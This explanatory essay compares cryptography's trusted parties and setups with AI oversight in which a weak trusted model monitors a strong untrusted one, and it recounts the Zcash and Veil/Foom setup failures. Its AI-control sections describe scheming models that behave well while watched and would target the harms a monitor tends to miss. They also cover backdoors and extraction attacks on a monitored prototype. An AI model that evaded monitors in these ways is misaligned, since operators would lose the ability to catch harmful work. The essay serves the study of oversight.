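# Weak trusted AI models compared with cryptography's trusted parties and trusted setup

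## What "trusted" means in cryptography and in AI oversight

In cryptography, a trusted party is a participant whose honesty cryptographers assume, rather than prove, in a security argument. Some plans for using powerful AI systems make a similar assumption about a weaker AI model. Operators presume that the weaker model is not working against them and use it to check a stronger model's output, while people review a small share of the results. Cryptographers have spent more than forty years studying the drawbacks of such assumptions and when they can do without them. AI researchers have used this vocabulary for only a few years, and they use "trusted" in a slightly different sense.

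Suppose that Alice and Bob are millionaires who want to know which of them is richer, but neither wants to tell the other how much they have. The problem is easy if they have a friend, Carol, whom they both trust. Each privately tells Carol a number, and she announces who is richer and keeps the numbers to herself. The arrangement depends entirely on Carol. She could announce the wrong name or tell Bob Alice's number, and nothing in the procedure would prevent or reveal it. Even an honest Carol can announce the wrong name if Alice gives her a false number.

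Yao posed this problem in *Protocols for Secure Computations* in 1982 and showed that Alice and Bob can solve it without Carol. One of his solutions uses a function that anyone can compute but only Alice can undo. Suppose Alice has four million and Bob six, and both know the fortunes lie between one and ten million.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, applies Alice's function to it and calls the result k. He sends Alice k − 5, which is k minus his fortune in millions, plus one.
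2. Alice undoes her function on ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The sixth result is x, but she cannot tell which of the ten Bob started from.
3. She divides all ten results by a random prime and keeps the remainders, trying another prime if any two remainders lie too close together. She sends Bob the prime and the remainders, leaving the first four alone (she has four million) and adding one to each of the other six.
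4. Bob looks at the sixth number. A match with the remainder of his own x would mean that Alice has at least as much as he does. It is one too high, so he is richer, and he tells her so.

Bob cannot work out Alice's fortune from the other nine numbers, because he cannot tell a remainder that she changed from one that she left alone. The protocol replaces Carol with the mathematical assumption that Bob cannot feasibly invert Alice's function. Bob could still lie in the last step. Yao proved that a more elaborate protocol can keep the chance of successful cheating below any level the designer chooses, provided that the other participant follows the rules. However, neither Carol nor any protocol could stop Alice from behaving throughout as if she had a different fortune.

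Cryptographers describe such threats by imagining an adversary who wants to learn a secret or spoil a result. A participant that the adversary controls is called a corrupted party. The term applies regardless of the participant's motive, so a hacked server and a bribed clerk are both corrupted.

Cryptographic theory uses an imaginary trusted party to define security. According to *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, the attempts to define a secure protocol share the idea that running it should be "just as good" as an idealised process in which everyone hands their inputs to a trusted party, who computes the answer and gives each participant the appropriate part. The protocol is secure if an adversary can do no more harm to it than to the idealised process. Because this trusted party is imaginary, nobody has to ask whether it deserves the role. Other systems depend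 on real trusted parties. Web browsers, for example, rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. A visitor who has never met the site's owner has to rely on the authority's word.

The word "trusted" can also describe an event. A trusted setup is a step carried out before a protocol runs, and the protocol's security depends on that step being done correctly. The setup produces a common reference string, the public parameters that all participants then use. Later runs don't need a trusted party, but whoever performed the setup may still hold a trapdoor, which is secret information that would let them break the protocol's security.

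### Weak verifiers and powerful provers

Alice and Bob are equals, but much of cryptography deals with unequal pairs, in which a prover offers a proof of a claim and a verifier with far less computing power checks it. A toy example shows how the weaker side can catch a false claim. A colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover with normal sight answers correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim only with negligible probability, a property called soundness.

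The colour-blind man can test the prover without ever gaining her eyesight or assuming anything about her conduct. But the test only works if he tosses the coin fairly, hides the outcome and counts the answers honestly.

In the commercial version, a client rents computation from a server. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) treats the client as the verifier and the server as the prover, and allows for a server that is deceptive, buggy or inept. Checking an answer is useful only if it takes considerably less work than solving the problem from scratch. The reason for a wrong answer hardly matters to the client, since a sound check rejects both mistakes and lies.

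In the standard definition of an interactive proof, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) restates for use in AI safety, the prover has no computational limit. The verifier may use randomness and must finish in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The paper's own constructions are stricter for both sides. An honest prover must also finish in polynomial time, while the verifier must run in close to the time it takes to read the input and may make comparatively few queries to an oracle, an outside source of answers. Soundness still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. An interactive argument is a weaker kind of system that is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, so its guarantee depends on the dishonest prover's computing power.

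### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the compliment it is in everyday speech. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, uses the US National Security Agency's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. His example is an agency employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy.

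*Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) draws a similar distinction between trusted and trustworthy. Something trusted has our confidence whether or not it deserves it, and if it fails, all guarantees are lost. A bank that has returned every deposit for 500 years counts as trustworthy, while one that goes bankrupt after ten years may have had its customers' trust without being trustworthy. The bankrupt bank is the more useful example here because it shows that a trusted part can fail through incompetence as well as treachery, with the same loss to depositors.

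The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that trusting people involves the risk that they will let us down. If we had a guarantee that they would come through, we would not need to trust them. The same holds for a component. A client who can check every answer does not need to trust the server to compute correctly, which is why cryptographers work so hard to replace trusted parties with checks.

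A check removes the need for trust only in what it checks, though. If Carol could prove to Alice that she had announced the right name, Alice would no longer depend on Carol's accuracy. She would still depend on Carol to keep what she knows secret, and it is hard to see what test could establish that Carol will never talk. Alice would also have to trust whatever runs the check, just as a client who verifies a server's answer relies on her own computer to run the verification. In most real systems, this chain of trust ends at something that people accept without proof, preferably something small and simple.

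### The trusted model

In AI oversight, people want to check a strong untrusted model, a more capable AI model that might be working against its operators, even if it isn't. The worry is that the model is scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing aims that its operators would reject. Good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming, since a schemer has every reason to behave well while someone is watching. Operators still want the strong model's work because it is the best they can get.

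Operators can check a strong model's work in two ways. The first is a weak trusted model, which is less capable than the strong model and presumed not to work against the operators. It is cheap enough to read everything the strong model produces. The second is human audit. People are slow and expensive, so they can review only a small, selected part of the work. For example, when the strong model proposes a command to run on a computer, the weak model can read the command first and pass the occasional suspicious one to a person.

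Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, set out this division of labour in 2023, crediting the original point to Ryan Greenblatt. He called a model trusted if we are sure it is not egregiously unaligned, and so is not treating us as adversaries. He used "unaligned" to describe a model that is trying to defeat its operators' safety measures in order to grab power, though the word often covers any departure from what a developer intended. A trusted model can therefore still be careless or poor at spotting errors.

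An aligned model can therefore be untrusted, since the label means only that operators lack assurance about the model. If a model is capable enough that its operators think it could be a schemer, they class it as untrusted even if it is in fact loyal. Shlegeris put the chance that deceptive models would become a notable problem before AI made human labour obsolete at less than 50 percent, but still thought the possibility worth planning for. Cryptographers similarly design for corrupted parties without claiming that any particular party is corrupt.

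The opposite combination, trusted but unaligned, should not occur on Shlegeris's definition. The employee in Anderson's airport story is trusted simply because others depend on him, whereas calling an AI model trusted in Shlegeris's sense also means that its operators have good grounds for being sure of its loyalty. If those grounds turn out to be bad, the operators will have mistakenly labelled a hostile model "trusted", and the label will not protect them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its post *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb…* gives the easiest ground for such assurance, which is that the model is too dumb to carry out a scheme.

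The assurance is also narrower than what engineers mean by trustworthiness, because it covers loyalty but not competence. A weak model with no hidden goals can still approve a harmful command it does not understand. This is the same kind of failure as the bankrupt bank's, and the damage may be as great as if the weak model had colluded with the strong one.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) brings the two fields closer together. It starts from a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power and a more powerful but untrustworthy prover, and makes both of them neural networks, the kind of program that underlies current AI models. This closely resembles pairing a weak trusted model with a strong untrusted one. But the paper assumes that the verifier is trustworthy, and an operator who wants to deploy a particular weak model has to find reasons to believe this assumption holds for that model.

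The capability gap is the difference in ability between the strong untrusted model and whatever checks it. A human auditor who is more capable than both models can, given time, catch what the weak model missed. Once the strong model surpasses the auditor too, both the weak model and the auditor are less capable than the model they are checking.

The table pairs parts of AI oversight with their counterparts in cryptography. The weak trusted model appears in two rows because the rest of the system depends on both its loyalty and its skill as a checker.

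| In cryptography | In AI oversight | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted party | Strong untrusted model | Designers plan for hostile behaviour without knowing whether it will occur |
| Trusted party | Weak trusted model | Security depends on its good conduct |
| Trusted setup | Training and testing of the weak model | Later users rely on a step that is already over |
| Powerful prover, weak verifier | Strong untrusted model, checked by the weak trusted model and human audits | The checker has less ability or less time than the party it checks |
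| Soundness | A low chance that harmful work passes the checks | Both limit how often the checker accepts what it should reject |

For each pair, the comparison has to answer two questions: what justifies the trust, and does that justification survive as the capability gap grows?

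## Which kind of trusted party a weak model resembles

In cryptography, a trusted party can be an imaginary party defined as a standard for judging real protocols, a live service such as a certificate authority or an arbiter, a setup that somebody carried out in advance, or hardware that runs programs and that cryptographers assume nobody can tamper with. How much of cryptography's reasoning applies to a weak trusted model depends on which of these the model resembles.

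### The imaginary party and the real protocol

To define security, cryptographers imagine the millionaires' friend Carol and compare a world that contains her with one that doesn't. Canetti and Fischlin's *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) uses a demanding version of this comparison. An extra program, called the environment, represents everything around the protocol and tries to tell the two worlds apart.

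1. In the real world, the environment gives Alice and Bob their inputs, and they exchange the messages that the protocol prescribes. An adversary reads the messages, decides when to deliver them and can take control of either participant.
2. In the ideal world, Alice and Bob never communicate with each other. They pass their inputs to Carol, who computes the results and returns them. A different adversary, called the simulator, can also take control of a participant, but it cannot see what Carol and an honest participant tell each other.
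3. In both worlds, the environment reads the outputs and can communicate with the adversary at any time. At the end, it guesses which world it is in.

The protocol is secure if, for every real-world adversary, there is a simulator that makes the two worlds indistinguishable to any environment. This definition lets designers plan a larger system as if Carol were part of it and then replace her with the protocol, even while any number of other protocols are running.

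### Why some trust remains

Alice and Bob cannot replace Carol without outside help for some tasks, such as commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice chooses a bit (zero or one) and tells Carol, who tells Bob only that Alice has chosen. Alice cannot change the bit afterwards, and Bob learns it only when she asks Carol to reveal it. Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between Alice and Bob alone can meet the two-world definition for commitment.

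To see why, suppose that such a protocol existed and that the adversary controls Alice. She forwards messages that the environment writes for her, and these commit her to a bit that the environment picked in secret. In the ideal world, the simulator has to give Carol that bit, so it must be able to extract the bit from the messages alone, or the environment could tell the two worlds apart. But a dishonest Bob could then run the same simulator on an honest Alice's messages and read her bit before she reveals it, which a commitment is supposed to prevent.

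The theorem applies to this strong definition of security. Two people can use simpler commitment protocols, but those are guaranteed to be secure only when no other protocols are running at the same time.

Alice and Bob can get around the theorem in two ways. They can use a common reference string, which lets the simulator generate the string itself and include a trapdoor, an advantage that a dishonest Bob lacks. Or they can get help from outside servers, if most of the servers remain uncorrupted.

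Both solutions still require trust. In one of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols, the common string includes a public encryption key, and anyone who holds the matching secret key can read every committed bit. In a later survey of such setups, Canetti wrote that how meaningful the guarantee is depends on whether the assumed setup is reasonable. In *Universally Composable Protocols with Relaxed Set-up Assumptions*, Barak, Canetti and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions and replaced the common string with a registry of participants' keys. This changes what the participants have to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust.

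Another theorem, from *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986), concerns participants who quit early. Two computers toss a coin by exchanging messages. If one stops responding, the other must still produce a result, so each has a default result ready at every round. The two defaults are independent before the first message but must agree most of the time by the last round, so the messages must gradually bring them into agreement. A cheat can exploit this by following the protocol up to some round, looking at her own default, and using it to decide whether to quit immediately or after one more message.

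For a protocol with r rounds, Cleve listed 4r + 1 simple cheating strategies and showed that one or more of them biases the honest computer's result by at least ε/(4r + 1), where ½ + ε is the minimum probability that two honest computers agree. If honest computers always agree and the protocol has 100 rounds, the bias is at least 1/802, so a cheating computer can make one side of the coin come up about 50.12 percent of the time. Cryptographers do not count this small advantage as negligible, because ten times as many rounds would reduce the bound only about tenfold.

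The same result holds for larger groups if half the members are faulty. If fewer than half are faulty, cryptographers can make the bias negligible under standard assumptions.

A participant who learns the result first can leave before the other learns it, and a biased coin is one example of this wider problem. In Yao's solution to the millionaires' problem, Bob finds out who is richer before Alice does, and he could end the exchange without telling her.

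### Arbiters, setups and sealed hardware

An honest third party can restore fairness if the participants can reach it when something goes wrong. Suppose Alice wants to exchange an electronic cheque for Bob's electronic airline ticket, and neither wants to go first. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, add an arbiter who becomes involved only if somebody cheats or crashes. Bob can encrypt his promised signature with the arbiter's public key so that Alice can check it without decrypting it. If he then takes her cheque and disappears, she brings the encrypted signature to the arbiter, who can decrypt it.

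The guarantee for every exchange depends on the arbiter, even though most exchanges never reach it. Asokan and his co-authors describe the arbiter as "always assumed to be honest" and eventually available.

A setup, by contrast, is over before Alice and Bob begin, so nobody has to stay available afterwards.

Hardware can also serve as the trusted party. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. A remote user can check which program is running by using a process called attestation. The user sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with a digital fingerprint of the program. The random number prevents a dishonest owner from reusing an old signature.

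The user still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the seal. *zk-Agreements* (2025) excludes physical tampering from the attacks it considers, along with most leaks through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists attacks that researchers have demonstrated on such hardware using cache timing, memory access patterns and instructions the processor runs ahead of time. Even if the seal is perfect, attestation only identifies the program and doesn't show that the program is any good.

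### The weak model in each role

The table compares the four cryptographic roles with a weak trusted model that is checking a strong model's work.

| Trusted part | When it acts | What it sees | Can users later do without it? | What follows if it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary party | Only in the definition | Every input | It was never there | Security, by definition |
| Arbiter | When a dispute arises | The disputed exchange | No, it must stay available | A proof of fairness |
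| Setup | Once, beforehand | No participant's input | Yes, if the trapdoor is gone | A proof of security for later runs |
| Sealed hardware | Whenever the program runs | Everything the program handles | No | Assurance that the named program ran unaltered |
| Weak trusted model | Whenever the strong model produces work | All of that work | Only where an exact check can replace it | No theorem |

When it is running, the weak model most resembles a live trusted party. It must be available whenever the strong model produces work, and a single mistake or betrayal can allow harm.

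However, the weak model has a harder job than the arbiter in an exchange of signatures. If Alice hands over a cheque and gets no ticket, she knows something is wrong and calls the arbiter. An operator who receives subtly sabotaged code may not notice, so the weak model has to read everything and find problems as well as judge them. A human auditor who reviews only flagged work is more like the on-call arbiter, but she depends on the weak model to flag it.

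The weak model's training is more like a setup, because developers finish it before the model checks anything. Someone who tampers with the training may leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input. A backdoor is the closest equivalent of a trapdoor, since it gives power to whoever knows about it.

The comparison with a setup has limits, though. A protocol specifies the distribution from which the common reference string should come, so it is clear what generating the string correctly means. Developers have no comparable specification for a loyal model, and they can carry out every step of training as planned and still produce a model with aims they did not intend. A reference string also does nothing after the setup, whereas a trained model keeps making judgements that operators have to trust long after training ends.

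To treat the weak model as a stand-in for an imaginary party, operators would need to define an ideal judge who rejects all harmful work and approves everything else, and then show that the weak model is indistinguishable from this judge. Canetti and Fischlin can write the rules for an ideal commitment service in a few lines. Nobody can do the same for a judge of harmfulness, so a proof would have nothing exact to compare the weak model with.

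Sealed hardware is more useful for running the weak model than as an analogy for it. Attestation can show operators that the model doing the checking is the one they chose, and that the strong model has not swapped or altered it. Operators would still need other reasons to think the model was a good choice.

### Honest but mistaken

In a cryptographic proof, an honest party follows its prescribed program. If the program is correct, an honest arbiter never rules wrongly. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, who also study fair exchange, include both parts of this assumption when they write that traders must trust the third party to perform "correctly and honestly". When a program carries out a fixed computation, making it correct is ordinary engineering. An instruction such as "flag any suspicious command" is not a fixed computation, so a model can follow it faithfully and still get the answer wrong.

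Trusting a weak model means trusting both its honesty and its competence, and improving one does little to make up for a lack of the other. Suppose operators think there is a 1 percent chance that their weak model is disloyal and would approve anything, and that a loyal model would miss a fifth of harmful outputs. The chance that a harmful output gets through is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 21 percent. Proving that the model was loyal would reduce this only to 20 percent.

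The true figure could be much worse, because a scheming strong model would look for the kinds of harm that the weak model tends to miss instead of choosing its outputs at random. An honest cryptographic party has no such weaknesses, since it computes the right answer on every input.

Operators also need different evidence for a model's competence and its honesty. They can measure its competence by testing it on cases whose answers they already know, but these tests don't measure its honesty.

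### A model as the third party

In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed giving Carol's job to an AI model in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, an arrangement they called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. To compare their fortunes, Alice and Bob would agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (32-bit whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each would then privately submit their wealth, and the model would output which of them is richer.

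Cryptography already solves that problem cheaply. The proposal is aimed at tasks that are too open-ended for a conventional protocol. For example, two research groups might want to know whether their projects overlap without revealing what they are working on. Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model with such a task:

- **Statelessness:** the model retains nothing from the data it handles, so it cannot leak the data later or treat a returning user differently.
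- **Information flow control:** fixed rules govern what goes in and comes out, and users can verify that the right model, prompt and rules are in force.
- **A trustworthy and capable model:** the model can do the task, and its behaviour matches what the participants expect.

They also assume that somebody has vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. They say all three conditions are only partly achievable today. Their thought experiment is a model built directly into a chip. The participants would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off and on to clear its memory.

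The main alternative is secure multiparty computation, a family of protocols that began with Yao. The participants express the task as a circuit of simple logical operations and evaluate it without revealing their inputs. Security depends on mathematical assumptions, some participants not colluding, or both. This works well for small, precise tasks, such as counting how many of five age groups two companies both sell to, but larger circuits require more computation and communication. A model can handle larger and vaguer tasks, but its security depends on what Shumailov and colleagues call "capability and trustworthiness".

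They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker and that further research can only partly strengthen it. Human language is often too imprecise to match a request to an exact mathematical function. Without such a function, nobody can fully prove that the model computes the right thing.

The output rule reduces how much the participants have to trust the model's honesty. A model that can output only "first" or "second" can reveal at most one bit through its answer, even if it is hostile. But the rule doesn't make the answer correct, which limits its value for AI oversight. A weak model that can only approve or reject a strong model's work also gives a one-bit answer, and a wrong answer can let harmful work through.

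Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model was competent enough for a simple checking task. They used a classic problem in which a prover claims to have coloured a graph's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. They generated 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes, linking each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.1. They showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, each graph with a proposed colouring and asked it to answer YES only if the colouring was valid.

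The model was right only 35 percent of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83 percent were valid (its precision), but it approved only 14 percent of the valid colourings (its recall). These figures imply that about 73 percent of all the colourings were valid, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 73 percent of the time. They also imply that the model approved about 8 percent of the invalid colourings. An overseer with this record would stop most bad work, but it would also reject 86 percent of good work, leaving human auditors to sort through the rejections.

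Gemini 1.5 Flash was bad at the task, and there is no reason to suspect disloyalty here. The prompt may have worsened its performance, because it describes colours numbered 1 to 3 but gives an example that also uses 0.

An ordinary program can do the same job perfectly. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, includes a short procedure that checks each link and rejects the colouring if the two linked nodes have the same colour. Even the largest graphs in Shumailov's test average only about 30 links. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that models were better at writing code for this check than at doing it themselves. A weak model that writes and runs such code would be closer to an honest cryptographic verifier, but only on tasks that have an exact test.

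The 35 percent figure applies to one model that is now old, and neither of two later studies of graph colouring shows how well a current model would perform as the checker. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) gave newer models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, colouring problems to solve, some of them disguised as groups of friends choosing shirts. It attributes the models' errors to invented features of the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed program, rather than a model, to check colourings.

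Duddu and He (2026) have since built a working prototype of the broader proposal, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It runs small language models inside sealed hardware, with attestations that identify the model, its inputs and its outputs. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, checks each answer before release and rewrites it if it reveals protected information. A typical answer takes about 11 seconds, or about 40 if it needs rewriting. By comparison, one cryptographic method for running a similar-sized model privately takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word).

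Their results show how far an average error rate can understate the danger from an adversary. In a reading task, one of the models, Ministral-8B, revealed protected details in about 1 percent of its answers to ordinary questions. When asked questions designed to extract those details, it revealed them in every answer. Duddu and He then trained the model to resist such attacks and added the second model as a monitor, which lowered the rate to about 3 percent, counting paraphrased details.

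The prototype is less impressive at giving correct answers. On the same task, the three protected models scored between 0.62 and 0.80 for overlap with the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The unprotected models had similar scores, so most of the shortfall comes from the models' own limits.

Duddu and He describe their guarantees as empirical, in contrast to the theoretical guarantees of cryptography. They also warn that the true leak rate may be higher than they report, because they used an automatic tool to decide which details were sensitive and did not count leaks of any details it missed. The count of paraphrased leaks may also be too low, because Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the judge of whether an answer had leaked anything, and it could miss the same leak in both roles.

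## How a trusted setup works and how it has failed

The appeal of a trusted setup is that a few people have to behave honestly only once, and everyone who uses the resulting common reference string can then rely on it for years. Cryptocurrency developers have tried this many times, because some of the shortest and fastest proofs only work with a specially prepared string. *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists more than 40 such setups, which organisers usually run as public events called ceremonies.

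Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, lets people make payments without revealing who paid whom or how much. The payer attaches a proof that the payment follows the rules, for instance that she is not spending the same coin twice. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals only that the claim is true. Anyone who holds the trapdoor from the setup can prove false claims and so create money from nothing, and the system's privacy makes the forgeries hard to spot.

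### Powers of tau

The ceremonies in the survey all produce a "powers of tau" string, named after the Greek letter τ, which stands for the trapdoor. The aim is to publish numbers that depend on τ without anyone learning τ.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Dave try this with small numbers. They start from 2 and work modulo 23, so they divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. Alice picks the secret 3 and raises 2 to that power. She publishes the result, 8, and deletes her 3.
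2. Bob picks the secret 5 and raises Alice's 8 to that power. He gets 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16. He publishes 16 and deletes his 5.
3. Dave picks the secret 7 and raises Bob's 16 to that power, which leaves a remainder of 18. He publishes 18 and deletes his 7.

The final 18 is 2 raised to the power 3 × 5 × 7, so τ is 105, which none of the three ever saw.

In a group this small, anyone can find the secret by listing the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18 and so on. The sixth power, 18, matches. The powers repeat every eleven steps, so the exponent 6 works as well as 105. The group in Ethereum's ceremony has more than 10⁷⁶ elements, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent.

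A real string must also include hidden versions of τ², τ³ and higher powers, so each participant raises the second number to the square of her secret, the third to the cube of her secret, and so on. In the toy version, the second number starts at 2 and becomes 6, then 9, then 8. Participants also attach proofs that they know their secrets, that the numbers still encode successive powers of τ, and that they did not use zero as a secret, which would erase everyone else's contribution.

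The string is useful because a prover can turn a computation into polynomials, which are expressions such as x² or x³ + 2x. She commits herself to a polynomial p by publishing a hidden version of p(τ), which she can calculate from the hidden powers without knowing τ. Later she may claim that p takes the value y at some point z. To back this up, she supplies a hidden number q, and the verifier accepts if

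q × (τ − z) = p(τ) − y.

The verifier sees only hidden versions of these numbers, but he can still check the multiplication with an operation called a pairing, which cryptographers make available by choosing groups that have one.

If the claim is true, the polynomial p(x) − y divides exactly by x − z, and the prover gets q from the quotient. If the claim is false, the division leaves a remainder, and cryptographers believe that a prover who doesn't know τ cannot feasibly find a q that fits. A prover who knows τ can skip the polynomials and divide one number by another to get a q that fits any y she chooses.

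In the toy version, τ acts as 6, and τ² acts as 3 because exponents wrap around at 11. The forger wants to prove the false claim that p(2) = 5 for the polynomial p(x) = x². She needs a q for which q × 4 equals 3 − 5, or −2. She chooses q = 5, which works because 20 and −2 differ by 22, a multiple of 11, and so count as the same number. The verifier then accepts the false claim.

### One honest participant is enough

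Since τ is the product of everyone's secrets, the participants can reconstruct it only if all of them collude. If Alice has deleted her 3, Bob and Dave can't work out τ by pooling their 5 and 7, at least in a mathematical group too large to search. Hacking Alice's computer afterwards doesn't help, because her secret is gone.

This is a much weaker assumption than the honest majority that a group coin toss requires, because the participants in a ceremony mainly have to ensure that nobody knows one particular number. If a participant stops responding, the coordinator can drop them and continue from the last good string.

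The last participant can bias the outcome slightly, because he sees the string before choosing his secret. Zcash's first ceremony prevented this by making participants commit to their secrets in advance, so the organisers had to fix the list of participants before it began. In a later protocol, people could join when they liked, and the coordinator finished by mixing in a number from a public source of randomness. This number removes the bias but adds no secrecy, since everyone can see it.

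Nobody can prove that they have deleted a secret, because digital data can be copied first, so organisers can offer only circumstantial evidence. Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants. According to Wang and colleagues, these included Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who was critical of the ceremony, and Edward Snowden, who had leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets. The participants handled their secrets on laptops they kept off all networks, passed data between machines on discs, and physically destroyed the laptops afterwards. Outsiders who wanted to use Zcash still had to believe that at least one of the six was honest.

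Ethereum, a larger cryptocurrency network, opened its 2023 ceremony to the public. The ceremony received 141,416 contributions in 208 days, according to the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development. Anyone who took part and deleted her own secret no longer had to depend on anyone else's honesty.

The number of contributions overstates the number of independent people, though. The Ethereum Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by single entities. These repeat contributions don't weaken the string, but a thousand contributions from one person who keeps all the secrets provide no protection.

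The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* says the "1-of-N" assumption could fail if every participant colluded or if every implementation of the software had a bug. The Ethereum Foundation wanted some secrets that did not come from the usual software, in case that software generated predictable ones, so some contributors used unusual sources of randomness. One team set off four pounds of explosive, recorded the tremor and destroyed the storage device with a rifle. Another contributor tracked his dog as it ate biscuits off the floor.

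Suppose that each of six participants independently has a 10 percent chance of leaking their secret. The chance that all six leak is one in a million. Now suppose that all six use the same program, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the program produces guessable secrets. The chance of failure is then at least 1 percent, however many people join, as long as they all use that program.

### Zcash's extra numbers

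Zcash's first setup failed because the published procedure that its six participants followed was wrong. Nobody has shown that any of them cheated.

A proof in the original Zcash contained pairs of numbers in which the second was the first raised to a secret exponent from the setup. The verifier checked that each pair matched. Since nobody was supposed to know the exponent, a prover could only make matching pairs by combining ready-made pairs from the setup. The setup was meant to supply these pairs only for the private part of a claim, such as payment details known only to the payer, but by mistake it also produced them for the public part. A cheat could take a valid proof, change its public statement, and multiply in some of the extra pairs to offset the change. The pairs would still match, so the verifier would accept a proof of a false statement.

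Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at Electric Coin Company, the business behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to present the ceremony's protocol at a workshop (Electric Coin Company, 2019). The software that ordinary users ran had left out the extra numbers, which were what a counterfeiter needed. But they did appear in the ceremony's transcript, which the company had put online and which helped outsiders verify the ceremony.

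The company took the transcript down and claimed it had been lost by accident. Only four people knew the truth while developers prepared an upgrade that replaced the proof system. The upgrade went live on 28 October 2018, and the company disclosed the flaw in February 2019, after privately warning two other cryptocurrency projects that had the same problem.

Expert reviewers had missed the mistake for years. A researcher at Microsoft analysed the original paper in 2015 and found a different error. The paper had no security proof of its own and relied largely on its similarity to an earlier scheme. Zcash's cryptographers later tried to write a proof and still did not find the mistake.

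Some independent implementations contained the same mistake because their programmers had copied it from the same paper. One widely used program left out the extra numbers that the paper called for, so it was safe when it generated its own parameters. Using several programs protects a ceremony against errors in any one of them, but not against an error in the instructions they all follow.

Electric Coin Company found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It looked for traces of an attack and monitored the total value in Zcash's private pool, which would fall below zero if people withdrew more than they had deposited. That test would miss a counterfeiter who withdrew a modest amount or left fake coins in the pool. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, treats it as unknown whether anyone used the flaw.

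The company also argued that very few people had the skill to find the flaw. Expert reviewers missed it for a long time, which supports this argument, since attackers would have had the same difficulty. But the reviewers' failure is equally good evidence that expert review can't establish that a procedure is correct.

### Veil and Foom's missing step

In February 2026, the private payments project Veil and the lottery Foom, both smaller projects, failed for a simpler reason. They used a sound procedure but skipped its last step. zkSecurity describes the two cases as the first known exploits of live systems of this kind.

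Both projects used Groth16, a popular proof system whose setup has two phases. The first produces powers of tau, which many projects can share. The second tailors the string to the claims a project wants to prove. At the start of the second phase, the software that both teams used sets two parameters, γ and δ, to the same placeholder value. Contributors are then supposed to multiply δ by secret random numbers, but nobody did this at Veil or Foom.

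To see why this was fatal, consider the equation that a Groth16 verifier checks. Written in terms of the hidden numbers, it is

A × B = α × β + V × γ + C × δ.

The prover supplies A, B and C. The setup supplies α, β, γ and δ, and anybody can calculate V from the public statement. All these numbers are available only in hidden form, but a forger can copy a hidden number without knowing its value. She sets A to α and B to β, so those terms cancel. She then needs a C that makes V × γ + C × δ equal zero.

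After a proper setup, finding that C requires the ratio of γ to δ, which nobody knows as long as at least one contributor was honest. If γ and δ are equal, the ratio is 1, and the forger sets C to −V. For example, if α is 3, β is 4, V is 5 and both γ and δ are 2, the verifier checks that 12 = 12 + 10 − 10 and accepts, whether or not the claim is true. zkSecurity demonstrated this by forging a proof that someone knew two numbers whose product is 999, without using any such numbers.

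At Veil, an attacker put 29 forged withdrawals into one transaction and took the pool's entire balance of 2.9 ether. Rekt's article *The Unfinished Proof* reports that Veil recovered everything, partly because the attacker gave the money back.

Foom held much more money than Veil. It had offered a bug bounty since June 2025, and after the attack on Veil became public, people realised that Foom had the same flaw. Hackers who wanted to protect the money drained Foom's contracts on two networks before a thief could. zkSecurity estimates the amount at about $1.5 million in its summary and about $1.4 million later in the same post. Rekt reports that CertiK, another security firm, estimated it at about $1.8 million, and gives its own figure of $2.26 million for the whole incident.

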